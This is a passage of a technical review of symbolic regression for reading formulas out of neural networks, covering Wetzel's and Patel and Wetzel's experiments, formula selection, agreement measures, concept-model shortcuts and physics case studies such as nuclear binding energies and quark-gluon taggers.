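(2x₁ + 3x₂) · 1 − (3x₁ + 4x₂) · 0.712 = −0.136x₁ + 0.152x₂,

which is zero only along one line.

Rows with negative inputs would have revealed the difference. At (−2, −2), the true gradient is (−10, −14), nearly opposite to the recovered one. At (3, −2), the true formula equals −1, which no square can. The weighted sum could therefore fit well only if nearly all the rows had positive inputs. On such rows, the true formula, in its factored form, would reduce the error by less than 0.001 while taking nine nodes instead of the weighted sum's five. Noise and imperfect training can easily hide a difference in error that small.

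The printed transformation for experiment 4 also seems to contain a slip, though the recovered formula itself is sound. Wetzel describes dividing by 0.32 and then squaring, but dividing 0.32 exp(x₁ − x₂) − x₃ by 0.32 already gives the printed result, exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃. Squaring that would produce a different function that carries less information, because it would give the same value to rows where the unsquared function is 2 and rows where it is −2.

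### Searching the labels directly

If the aim is only to find the decision formula, a search program can fit one to the labels without a network. Wetzel tried this on the same six tables with the same program and settings. Labels were y = 1 or −1, and the error of a formula T was the hinge loss, the average of

max(0, 1 − y · T(x)).

A row adds nothing to this loss if T has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1. For the four plots in the register, wd − 6 is −2, −2, 2 and 2, and 2w + 2d − 11 is −3, −1, 1 and 1. Both formulas have zero loss, so the labels can't distinguish area from width plus depth, but the gradients of a network that computes the area can.

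The direct search found the exact boundary, including the threshold, in experiments 1, 3 and 4, and nothing meaningful in the other three. Wetzel suggests that a network learns better than a genetic search and smooths out noise. The gradient search also uses information from every row, while the hinge loss depends only on rows that are misclassified or close to the boundary. Finally, the direct search has to use nodes for the threshold.

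The gradient search found the correct form of the formula in experiments 1, 3, 4 and 5. By this stricter standard, the two methods differ by one formula, a smaller gap than six suitable solutions against three. Six tables are too few to establish how often training a network first would help.

### Twelve Siamese networks

Patel and Wetzel ran the same kind of test on neurons trained without the concept as a label. Their Siamese networks learned only which rows belonged together, such as two measurements of the same particle, so the correct answer is a quantity that stays the same within each group. In the table, v is velocity, x is position, and E and B are the electric and magnetic fields.

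| Data | Columns | True quantity | Retrieved formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 matrices | 4 | A₁₁ + A₂₂ | (A₁₁ + A₂₂)/(−0.878) |
| 2 × 2 matrices with equal traces | 4 | A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁ | A₁₂A₂₁ − A₁₁A₂₂ |
| 3 × 3 matrices | 9 | A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ | A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ |
| 3 × 3 antisymmetric matrices | 9 | A₁₂² + A₂₃² + A₁₃² | A₁₂A₂₁ + A₂₃A₃₂ + A₁₃A₃₁ |
| 4 × 4 matrices | 16 | A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ + A₄₄ | A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ + A₄₄ |
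| Electromagnetic fields | 6 | E₁B₁ + E₂B₂ + E₃B₃ | E₁B₁ + E₂B₂ + E₃B₃ |
| Motion in the potential ½x² | 2 | ½v² + ½x² | v² + x² |
| Motion in the potential sin x | 2 | ½v² + sin x | v² + 2 sin x |
| Motion in the potential ½x² + ¼x⁴ | 2 | ½v² + ½x² + ¼x⁴ | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| Motion in the potential ½x² + exp(x + 1) | 2 | ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1) | v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684) |
| Orbits in the potential −1/r² | 4 | x₁v₂ − x₂v₁ | x₂v₁ − x₁v₂ |
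| Events in spacetime | 4 | t² − x₁² − x₂² − x₃² | x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − t² |

Most of the differences are harmless. The four energies came out doubled, which removes the fractions and makes the formulas shorter. Doubling exp(x + 1) gives exp(x + 1 + ln 2), or exp(x + 1.693), so the retrieved 1.684 is nearly right. Five of the twelve formulas have the opposite sign from the true quantity. This is expected because the training loss uses only squared differences between outputs, so a neuron that outputs the negative of a concept has the same loss.

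For antisymmetric matrices, the retrieved formula equals the true one with its sign reversed, because A₂₁ = −A₁₂ and the diagonal entries are zero. But only the anchor matrices in the training triplets were antisymmetric. Their matching partners generally were not, and for those the conserved quantity also contains the products A₁₁A₂₂ + A₂₂A₃₃ + A₁₁A₃₃.

For example, the anchor with A₁₂ = 1, A₂₁ = −1 and zeros elsewhere could be paired with the matrix whose rows are (−1, 2, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The full quantity is 1 for both matrices, but the retrieved formula gives −1 for the anchor and −2 for its partner. Patel and Wetzel took gradients only at the anchors, where the missing products have zero gradient, and expected a formula that was valid there. The retrieved formula describes the neuron at the anchors but can't explain how the network recognises a matching pair.

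Patel and Wetzel also used the true formula to score the results. For each network, the search returned a Pareto front of formulas, and they reported the one that most closely matched the true formula. They note that this was often, but not always, the formula at the steepest drop in error. The twelve successes therefore show that the right formula was on the front, which is easier to achieve than selecting it without knowing the true formula.

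Tan and colleagues encountered the selection problem when they asked a small language model to do arithmetic and searched for formulas that reproduced its answers. For addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct formula was on the front, but the automatic score ranked a longer one with extra terms higher. They attribute the extra terms to systematic errors in the model's answers. If so, the longer formulas may describe the model better, even though they are arithmetically incorrect.

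### Formulas that match only on a narrow range

In some of the twelve experiments, the network at first learned a polynomial that approximated the true formula. When Patel and Wetzel generated new data with a wider range of values, the network learned the expected expressions instead.

Smooth functions look like polynomials over short distances. Between −0.5 and 0.5, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.0003, so training data from that range alone gives a network almost no basis for learning the sine rather than the polynomial. At x = 3, however, sin x is 0.14 and the polynomial is −1.5.

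SymTorch's demonstration table has the same problem, because the values in all its columns lie between 0 and 1. Replacing sin x₄ with x₄ − x₄³/6 would change the label by at most 0.011, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.04. A method that returned the polynomial would fail the test despite its very small error.

An approximate formula can also be shorter than the true one. For the potential ½x² + ¼x⁴, the search also proposed a formula containing exp(x²), which equals 1 + x² + ½x⁴ plus higher powers of x. The terms x² + ½x⁴ are twice the potential, which is the position part of the doubled energy. The approximation is close only when x is small. At x = 0.5, exp(x²) − 1 is 0.284 and the true expression is 0.281, but at x = 2 they are 53.6 and 12.

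Patel and Wetzel could recognise a stand-in formula because they knew the right one, and they could widen the range of the data because they generated it. Someone with a fixed table of patient data can do neither, so they can only report the range of each column alongside the formula and avoid using the formula outside those ranges.

### What the tables leave out

These tests cover a small part of what real tables contain. The five classification tables have two or three columns, all numerical and all relevant. The matrix tables have up to 16 columns, but the formula recovered from the largest is a sum of four of them. No table has categorical columns, for which gradients are a poor guide. The classification data had only 1% noise, and the Siamese data came from exact transformations and simulations. Each Siamese network also ended in a single neuron, so the search did not have to handle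 a concept spread over several neurons.

Patel and Wetzel's experiments extend the classifier tests, but they are not an independent replication because Wetzel worked on both. The newer tests below come from other groups and use other methods instead of the gradient search, but they examine difficulties that the search would face on a larger scale.

Longer formulas are one such difficulty. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) used polynomials, whose coefficients serve as the columns and whose type of roots serves as the label. For a quadratic ax² + bx + c, the sign of b² − 4ac shows whether the roots are real. The corresponding rule for a cubic ax³ + bx² + cx + d uses the sign of

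b²c² − 4ac³ − 4b³d − 27a²d² + 18abcd.

The cubic rule takes 47 nodes when written out with products, well over Wetzel's limit of 30. Symbolic regression could find simple rules but struggled beyond the quadratic case, while neural networks scored above 84%. Reading a formula from a network would be most useful here, because the network has learned something the direct search can't find. Whether a gradient search could find the cubic rule is untested.

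*Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data* (2026) tested an equation-learner network on 31 known equations, and the network recovered the exact structure of 19. Some of the other 12 formulas were near misses. For β(1 + α cos θ), which describes the directions of particles from a decay, the learned formula contained the two true terms plus some extra ones with negligible effect. This counts as a failure under exact matching, although dropping the extra terms would give the right formula. On simple benchmarks, PySR often recovered the exact structure more reliably than the equation learner.

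### Finding where the error arose

A formula can be wrong because the network didn't learn the concept or because the search didn't recover what the network learned. Comparing the final formula with the true one isn't enough to determine which happened. In experiment 5, for example, the error in the constant 0.479 could come from either the network or the search.

*Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods* (2026) concerns a model of how people make quick decisions, with four parameters per person. The experimenters simulated people with known parameters, then estimated those parameters from the simulated data in three ways: with the exact probability formula, with a network trained to imitate it, and with a short formula fitted to the network. With the exact formula, the correlation between true and estimated parameters was at least 0.98, so the data contained enough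 information to recover them. Any loss of accuracy with the network is therefore due to the network, and any further loss with the short formula is due to that formula.

One could check the gradient search in a similar way by running it on the gradients of the true formula, then on those of the network, and comparing the results. If the search still returned 0.479 from the exact gradients, the network would not be the cause of the error. Ibata and colleagues did the first half of this check when they ran their own search on exact values and gradients.

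The network can be the weak point. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find a conserved quantity in the motion of a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. The loss penalised changes in the output over time within each trajectory and required outputs to vary between trajectories. The table gives the squared correlation between the network's output and the true energy, with and without a small extra loss that used the known energy at the start of each trajectory.

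| System | Without known energy | With known energy |
|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.711 | 0.997 |
| Pendulum | 0.0006 | 0.997 |
| Mass on a spring | 0.0002 | 0.996 |

Patel and Wetzel's networks, by contrast, found the energy of a mass on a spring without any energy labels. This is probably because their loss penalises similar outputs for any two trajectories with different energies. Bukowski and colleagues' loss only requires the output to vary somewhat between trajectories. The squared difference between the energy and its average across trajectories would satisfy that loss, since it is conserved and varies between trajectories, but it could have almost no correlation with the energy. The moments were also only 0.005 seconds apart, so a quantity that drifts slowly would incur little penalty.

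Too little training can have a similar effect. Bukowski and colleagues also trained a simpler model, a weighted sum of candidate terms, on the pendulum. The pendulum's energy is ½ω² − 9.81 cos θ, where θ is the angle and ω is the angular velocity. After a short training run, the model relied mostly on ω² and had a squared correlation of 0.78 with the energy. With more data and longer training, the squared correlation rose to 0.9998. A perfect search applied to the first model would have returned something close to ω², which describes that model correctly but is not the formula for the energy.

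### Tables with no formula to find

A good test includes cases where there is no formula to find, since a method may return one anyway. In *From Data to Laws*, Ray (2026) simulated nine systems, four listed as having a conservation law and five as having none. A network learned a nearly constant quantity for each system, and several searches proposed formulas for it. The method accepted a formula only if it varied by less than 1% along test trajectories and at least ten times more between trajectories than within them. By Ray's count, the method found a law in all four systems listed as having one and in none of the other five.

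However, the answer key has at least two errors. Among the five systems it lists as having no conservation law, one is a frictionless double pendulum, which conserves energy. Another is the restricted three-body problem, which in its standard circular form conserves a quantity called the Jacobi constant. The test therefore scores a method as correct when it misses these laws.

The scoring of the other four systems is also too generous, because a formula was accepted if it stayed nearly constant, even if it didn't match the known law. For two masses joined by springs, the true law is the total energy, but one accepted formula was a logarithmic function of the sum of the momenta. That sum isn't conserved, because the outer springs pull on the masses from fixed points. Ray also chose some of the building blocks separately for each system, and supplied logarithms for a predator–prey model whose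 law contains them. A user studying an unknown system would not have known to do this.

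## What a match with the ground truth shows

When a researcher generates a table from a formula and trains a network on it, the rule that produced the labels and the function the network learned are both ground truths. A recovered formula can match one without matching the other, but it must match the learned function to explain the network.

### When the network departs from the rule

Wetzel's seventh experiment had two equally useful products, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. The formula fitted to the labels was x₁x₂, but the gradient search returned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ for the network. With a threshold of 1 for the single product and 2 for the sum, both formulas can classify every noise-free row correctly, because the two products are always on the same side of 1. The formulas disagree only on rows that the table leaves out.

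| x₁x₂ | x₃x₄ | Possible in the table? | x₁x₂ above 1 | x₃x₄ above 1 | Sum above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | 0.5 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | no | yes | no | no |

A test that compared formulas only with the rule might rank x₁x₂ above the sum, because only the product appears in the rule. But someone who took x₁x₂ as the explanation would wrongly expect x₃ and x₄ to have no effect on the network's output.

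Noise in the data may be one reason training favoured the sum. It can move a product from just above 1 to just below it. The other product is usually farther from 1, so the sum still falls on the right side of its threshold.

### Two formulas with the same boundary

Even when the data contain only one concept, the labels may not determine its formula. In Wetzel's sixth experiment, which had six columns, a row belonged to the first class if

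x₁x₂ / D > 1, where D = (x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)².

The gradient search returned x₁x₂ − D, with subtraction instead of division. According to Wetzel, the algorithm most likely learned a Taylor approximation, 1/(1 + x) ≈ 1 − x, and dropped the constants, which do not affect gradients. When x₁x₂ and D are both close to 1, the quotient is close to 1 + x₁x₂ − D. For x₁x₂ = 1.1 and D = 0.9, the quotient is 1.22 and the approximation is 1.20.

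Another explanation needs no approximation. D is a sum of squares, so it is positive unless x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆. Multiplying both sides of the condition by a positive D gives x₁x₂ > D, or x₁x₂ − D > 0. The two formulas therefore have the same boundary, and a network that computes the difference can be just as accurate as one that computes the quotient.

Neither formula is a relabelling of the other, because the same difference x₁x₂ − D can go with different quotients x₁x₂/D. The difference is 1 both when x₁x₂ = 2 and D = 1 and when x₁x₂ = 4 and D = 3, but the quotient is 2 in the first case and about 1.33 in the second.

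The explanations differ on what the network learned. If it learned the quotient and the search only approximated it, the quotient should match the network's gradients better than the difference does on rows far from the boundary. At x₁x₂ = 4 and D = 1, a small change in D affects the quotient four times as much as the same change in x₁x₂, but the two changes affect the difference equally. On the boundary, the two formulas have parallel gradients, so rows there can't show which one the network learned.

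The search could use division, and the quotient and the difference have the same number of nodes. So if the search evaluated the quotient, the difference must have matched the network better. But a genetic search may never have evaluated it. Computing the quotient's error on the network's gradients would show which formula fits better.

### Choosing a formula without knowing the answer

Wetzel calls all the formulas on a Pareto front equally valid and, like Patel and Wetzel, reports the one closest to the known answer. Someone without the answer would have to rely on the steepest drop in error, which often but not always identifies the right formula.

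The steepest drop can also be only slightly steeper than the next. On the front that Tan and colleagues published for the particle network, the two best scores were 0.35 and 0.34. The rule would have selected the shorter formula if its error had been 2% lower, and that formula gives the two directions of the force the wrong relative weights.

A blind test would measure how often a user picks the right formula:

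1. One person chooses the formulas, generates the tables and keeps the formulas secret. Some tables should have labels that follow no short formula, and some should need an operation that the search lacks.
2. A second person fixes the operations, the size limit and the selection rule in advance. This person trains the networks and submits one formula for each, or reports that none is good enough.
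3. The first person compares each submission with the secret formula, using a definition of a match that both agreed on beforehand. A separate comparison on new rows checks it against the network.
4. They repeat the test with different random starts for the training and the search, and count every run.

If the right formula were on the front in 90% of runs and the selection rule picked it in 70% of those, the success rate would be 63%. This is the rate that matters to someone with a real table, because they don't know the right formula and have to rely on the selection rule.

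### Measures of agreement

The comparison with the network also needs a measure that distortion does not affect. Suppose a neuron stores the cube of a plot's area, (wd)³, and a search returns two candidate formulas, wd and wd². The four plots, with width given first, measure 1 by 2, 3 by 1, 2 by 2 and 2 by 4, and only the last is large enough for a permit.

| Measure | wd (right) | wd² (wrong) | Does distortion affect it? |
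|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with the best threshold | 100% | 100% | No |
| Linear correlation with the neuron | 0.976 | 0.996 | Yes |
| Rank correlation with the neuron | 1 | 0.8 | Only its sign, if the distortion decreases |
| Average squared distance between normalised gradients | 0 | 0.08 | No, if the distortion increases |

Accuracy can't distinguish the formulas because both rank the last plot highest. Linear correlation is higher for the wrong formula because squaring the depth happens to approximate part of the cube. Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the plots, identifies the right formula, and so do the gradients.

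The last two measures have different weaknesses. A wrong formula can have a high rank correlation if the columns rise and fall together. Gradients depend on the units of the columns, and they can agree perfectly even when the neuron is not a function of the formula. Rank correlation can detect that failure, so it makes sense to report both.

Wetzel used linear correlation to check the result of the seventh experiment and calls the network's correlation with either single product very low. That can't be literally true if the two products vary equally. Because they tend to be high or low together, each would then have a correlation of at least 0.71 with their sum. The network closely follows the sum, so its correlation with each product would be nearly as high. A correlation of 0.7 with a concept is therefore poor evidence that a network uses that concept.

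A rank-based measure such as AUC can miss large differences in calibration. In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026) examined networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, by whether a quark or a gluon started them. They trained a small network on the number of particles n in each jet, then searched for formulas that reproduced its output. The simple formula 17.7/n and a much longer one had the same AUC, 0.839, because both decrease as n grows and so rank the jets identically. But the calibration error, which measures how far the scores are from true probabilities, was 11.34 for the simple formula and 1.08 for the longer one. The simple formula is therefore enough to identify the concept, but not to replace the network's probabilities.

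### How many rows a comparison needs

Any measure of agreement comes from a limited sample of rows. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far the sample can mislead someone who picks the concept most similar to a neuron from a fixed list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen concept's true similarity is at most 2r below that of the best concept on the list. If similarity is the share of rows on which the concept and the neuron, both reduced to yes or no, agree, then

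r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) ),

where |C| is the number of concepts and n the number of rows. For 200 concepts and δ = 0.05, the possible loss 2r is about 13 percentage points with 1,000 rows and 4 with 10,000. A longer list costs little, because only its logarithm counts. With 20,000 concepts and 10,000 rows, the loss is still only about 5 points.

Rare concepts are a problem for AUC. If 1% of the rows have the concept, r is ten times as large, so even 10,000 rows give a possible loss of about 42 points. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy settled near its true value faster than the other four measures. But that value can be misleading. In one simulated case, the neuron was active for 5% of the inputs and the concept was present in 0.1%. Accuracy was 95%, although only 1.8% of the inputs that activated the neuron had the concept.

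Yan and colleagues also measure stability by drawing 100 new samples from the original one, with replacement, and choosing each neuron's concept again for every sample. They tested this only on image networks. In one standard network, the concept that NetDissect, an older method, chose most often for a neuron came up in 79% of the samples on average. For CLIP-Dissect, a newer method, the figure was 67%. In another network, NetDissect's figure was 28%.

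Their procedure can also return a small set of concepts instead of a single one, covering, for example, 95 of the 100 choices. They guarantee that this set contains the right concept if the list includes it and it is clearly more similar to the neuron than the other concepts are. However, the proof treats the 100 samples as independent, although they all come from the same original rows. If those rows are unrepresentative, most of the samples can give the same wrong concept.

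The same resampling would be useful for formulas. If the search returned wd on most samples of the rows and width plus depth on the rest, a user would learn more than from a single front. But a stable answer can still be wrong, because the closest substitute may be chosen every time if the right concept is not on the list or the right operation is missing from the search.

### Perfect predictions from the wrong concepts

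Concept models trained without concept labels have a similar problem, because several sets of concepts may fit the task labels. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call the wrong sets reasoning shortcuts. In one of their tasks, a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The intended concepts are the digits, but a model that recognises only whether each digit is odd can predict just as well.

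They count a learned concept as correct if it equals one true concept after an invertible relabelling and the head reverses that relabelling. Distortion allows a neuron the same freedom. They also prove that every model with a perfect fit has correct concepts if the task allows no shortcut that assigns definite concept values to each input. The proof assumes, among other things, that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label.

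Perhaps few tasks meet this condition. When the head is learned rather than supplied, Bortolotti and colleagues count about 100,000 shortcuts in the odd-or-even task with only the digits 0 to 4. Predicting the sum allows no shortcuts, because a sum of 0 can only come from two zeros, a sum of 1 from a zero and a one, and so on through all the digits.

The experiments followed this pattern. When predicting the sum, a concept bottleneck model without concept labels had F1 scores of 0.98 for the label and 0.99 for the concepts, where 1 is perfect. On the odd-or-even task, the five models that learned their own heads scored at least 0.90 for the label but no more than 0.49 for the concepts. Even a model given the correct head scored only 0.43 for the concepts.

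The error appeared when the bottleneck model was tested on new combinations of digits. Bortolotti and colleagues left all pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second out of training, then tested the model on those pairs. Some versions received labels for the digits, and some also learned the head from correct examples of how the digits determine the answer.

| Digit labels | Examples for the head | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs |
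|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | all | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| all | none | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| all | all | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The model without help may have learned to answer "odd" only when the first digit is odd and the second is even. This rule gives the right answer for every familiar pair but the wrong answer for every new one.

The inputs are images, but the argument applies equally to tables. More detailed labels leave fewer possible explanations. For example, if Wetzel's sixth experiment had used the quotient's value as the label, instead of whether it exceeded 1, a network that computed the difference would have made large errors.

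### Benchmarks with known concepts

A benchmark can reveal such errors only if its concepts are known and accurately labelled. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. Of the ten most common data sets, nine consist of images and one consists of text, and all ten have at least one problem with their concepts, such as missing labels or concepts that depend on the annotator's judgement.

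They therefore built two artificial tasks. One is to sort drawings of fictional robots into two types by their body parts, and the other is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The experimenter can change the rule, how finely the concepts divide the cases, how many concept labels are wrong or missing, and who corrects the concepts.

In the main robot experiment, an ordinary network was 88% accurate. The concept bottleneck model's accuracy depended on its list of concepts:

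| Concept list | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts a person might list from the training robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The second list, with labels from an image model | 71.9% | 53.6% |

The second list failed because it named six specific foot shapes instead of the general property in the rule, whether the feet are pointed. Forty percent of the test robots had a foot shape not on the list, so all their foot concepts were false. The model was right about only 77% of these robots even with every concept corrected, compared with 92% of the others.

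Corrections harmed the third model because of leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues showed this by rounding the model's concept scores to yes or no. Rounding changed none of its answers about the concepts, but accuracy fell about as much as it had after the corrections, so the model had relied on information that rounding removed.

A plausible constraint caused another failure. The true rule gives knees a negative weight, but someone who doesn't know this might require the weight to be zero or positive. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, so someone checking only accuracy would have accepted the constraint. But correcting every concept improved predictions by only 1 or 2 percentage points instead of about 8. The image detector could not recognise knees, so this concept most needed correcting, but the constrained model did not use it.

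The benchmark can also produce tables. In the robot tables, each concept is a column containing its true value, so they test how a model combines concepts but not whether it can find them. The Sudoku task is closer to concept discovery because each of its 27 concepts is a condition on nine cells, such as "row 5 contains every digit once". In one experiment, the models trained on the digits themselves, with 30% of the training labels reversed. The ordinary network lost about 20 points of accuracy, a bottleneck model with a learned head lost about 5, and a bottleneck model with the correct rule built in lost none.

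### A nuclear formula with a textbook rival

For most real tables, the true formula is unknown, but experts may know part of it. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) studied networks that predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons Z and neutrons N. One property is the binding energy, the energy needed to break a nucleus into separate particles. A textbook formula from 1935 approximates it as

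a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + a pairing term,

where A = Z + N and the pairing term depends on whether Z and N are even or odd.

Kitouni and colleagues reduced the network's last hidden layer to its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, and compared them with the textbook terms. The first component resembled the term proportional to A. This is weak evidence, because any accurate network has to reproduce the roughly proportional growth of binding energy with A. Another component followed the even-odd pattern of the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern resembling a later correction to the 1935 formula, which accounts for the extra stability of nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons. This match is harder to explain as a coincidence because the pattern is so specific.

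The network's learned vectors for successive values of Z and N form a spiral. Stretching this spiral by 20% inside the network shifted the predicted energy per particle by a nearly constant amount, as a larger a₁ would, which shows that the network uses the spiral to make its predictions.

Finally, they searched for formulas for the components and combined two of them to predict binding energy in thousands of electronvolts (keV):

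−88,063(−0.09 + 10⁻⁶Z²)[A + 2.5 sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] − 171,332 · 0.97ᴺ + 95,815.

The first factor makes physical sense. It gives about 7,900 keV per particle and falls as Z increases, as expected from protons repelling each other. The sine has no counterpart in the textbook formula.

The new formula's typical error was about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the textbook one. Kitouni and colleagues fitted its outer coefficients to measured energies, so the comparison is fair only if the textbook coefficients were fitted to the same data. They acknowledge that the new formula is harder to interpret. It also falls far short of fully explaining the network, whose errors on its training data were only tens of keV.

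### Formulas for a different network

The quark–gluon study shows a different gap. Its main network, ParticleNet-Lite, uses the individual particles in a jet and has an AUC of 0.902. Vent and colleagues found that they could recover this performance from five principal components of the network's 64 internal features, and that the first component closely tracked the number of particles.

They fitted their formulas to a smaller network instead of ParticleNet-Lite. They trained this smaller network on seven quantities that physicists already use, such as the number of particles and how evenly they share the jet's momentum. The smaller network and the best formula, which used five of the seven quantities, both had an AUC of 0.874. The formula therefore approximates the smaller network and can't account for whatever raises ParticleNet-Lite's AUC to 0.902.

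Even for the smaller network, five runs of the search with the same size limit produced five different formulas, all with an AUC of 0.874. In one, the number of particles had a term of its own, 0.56/n, while in another it was multiplied by several other quantities. Vent and colleagues also found that the formulas gave nearly identical distributions of scores, but formulas can match in both AUC and score distribution and still disagree about individual jets.

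On jets from a different simulation program, the AUC fell to 0.801 for the formula, 0.796 for the smaller network and 0.804 for ParticleNet-Lite. Vent and colleagues take this as a sign that the formula shares the weaknesses of the network it approximates. However, the two programs produce different numbers of particles per jet, so any classifier that relies heavily on that number would probably do worse. A more direct test would compare how each formula and ParticleNet-Lite rank individual jets, especially among jets with the same number of particles.
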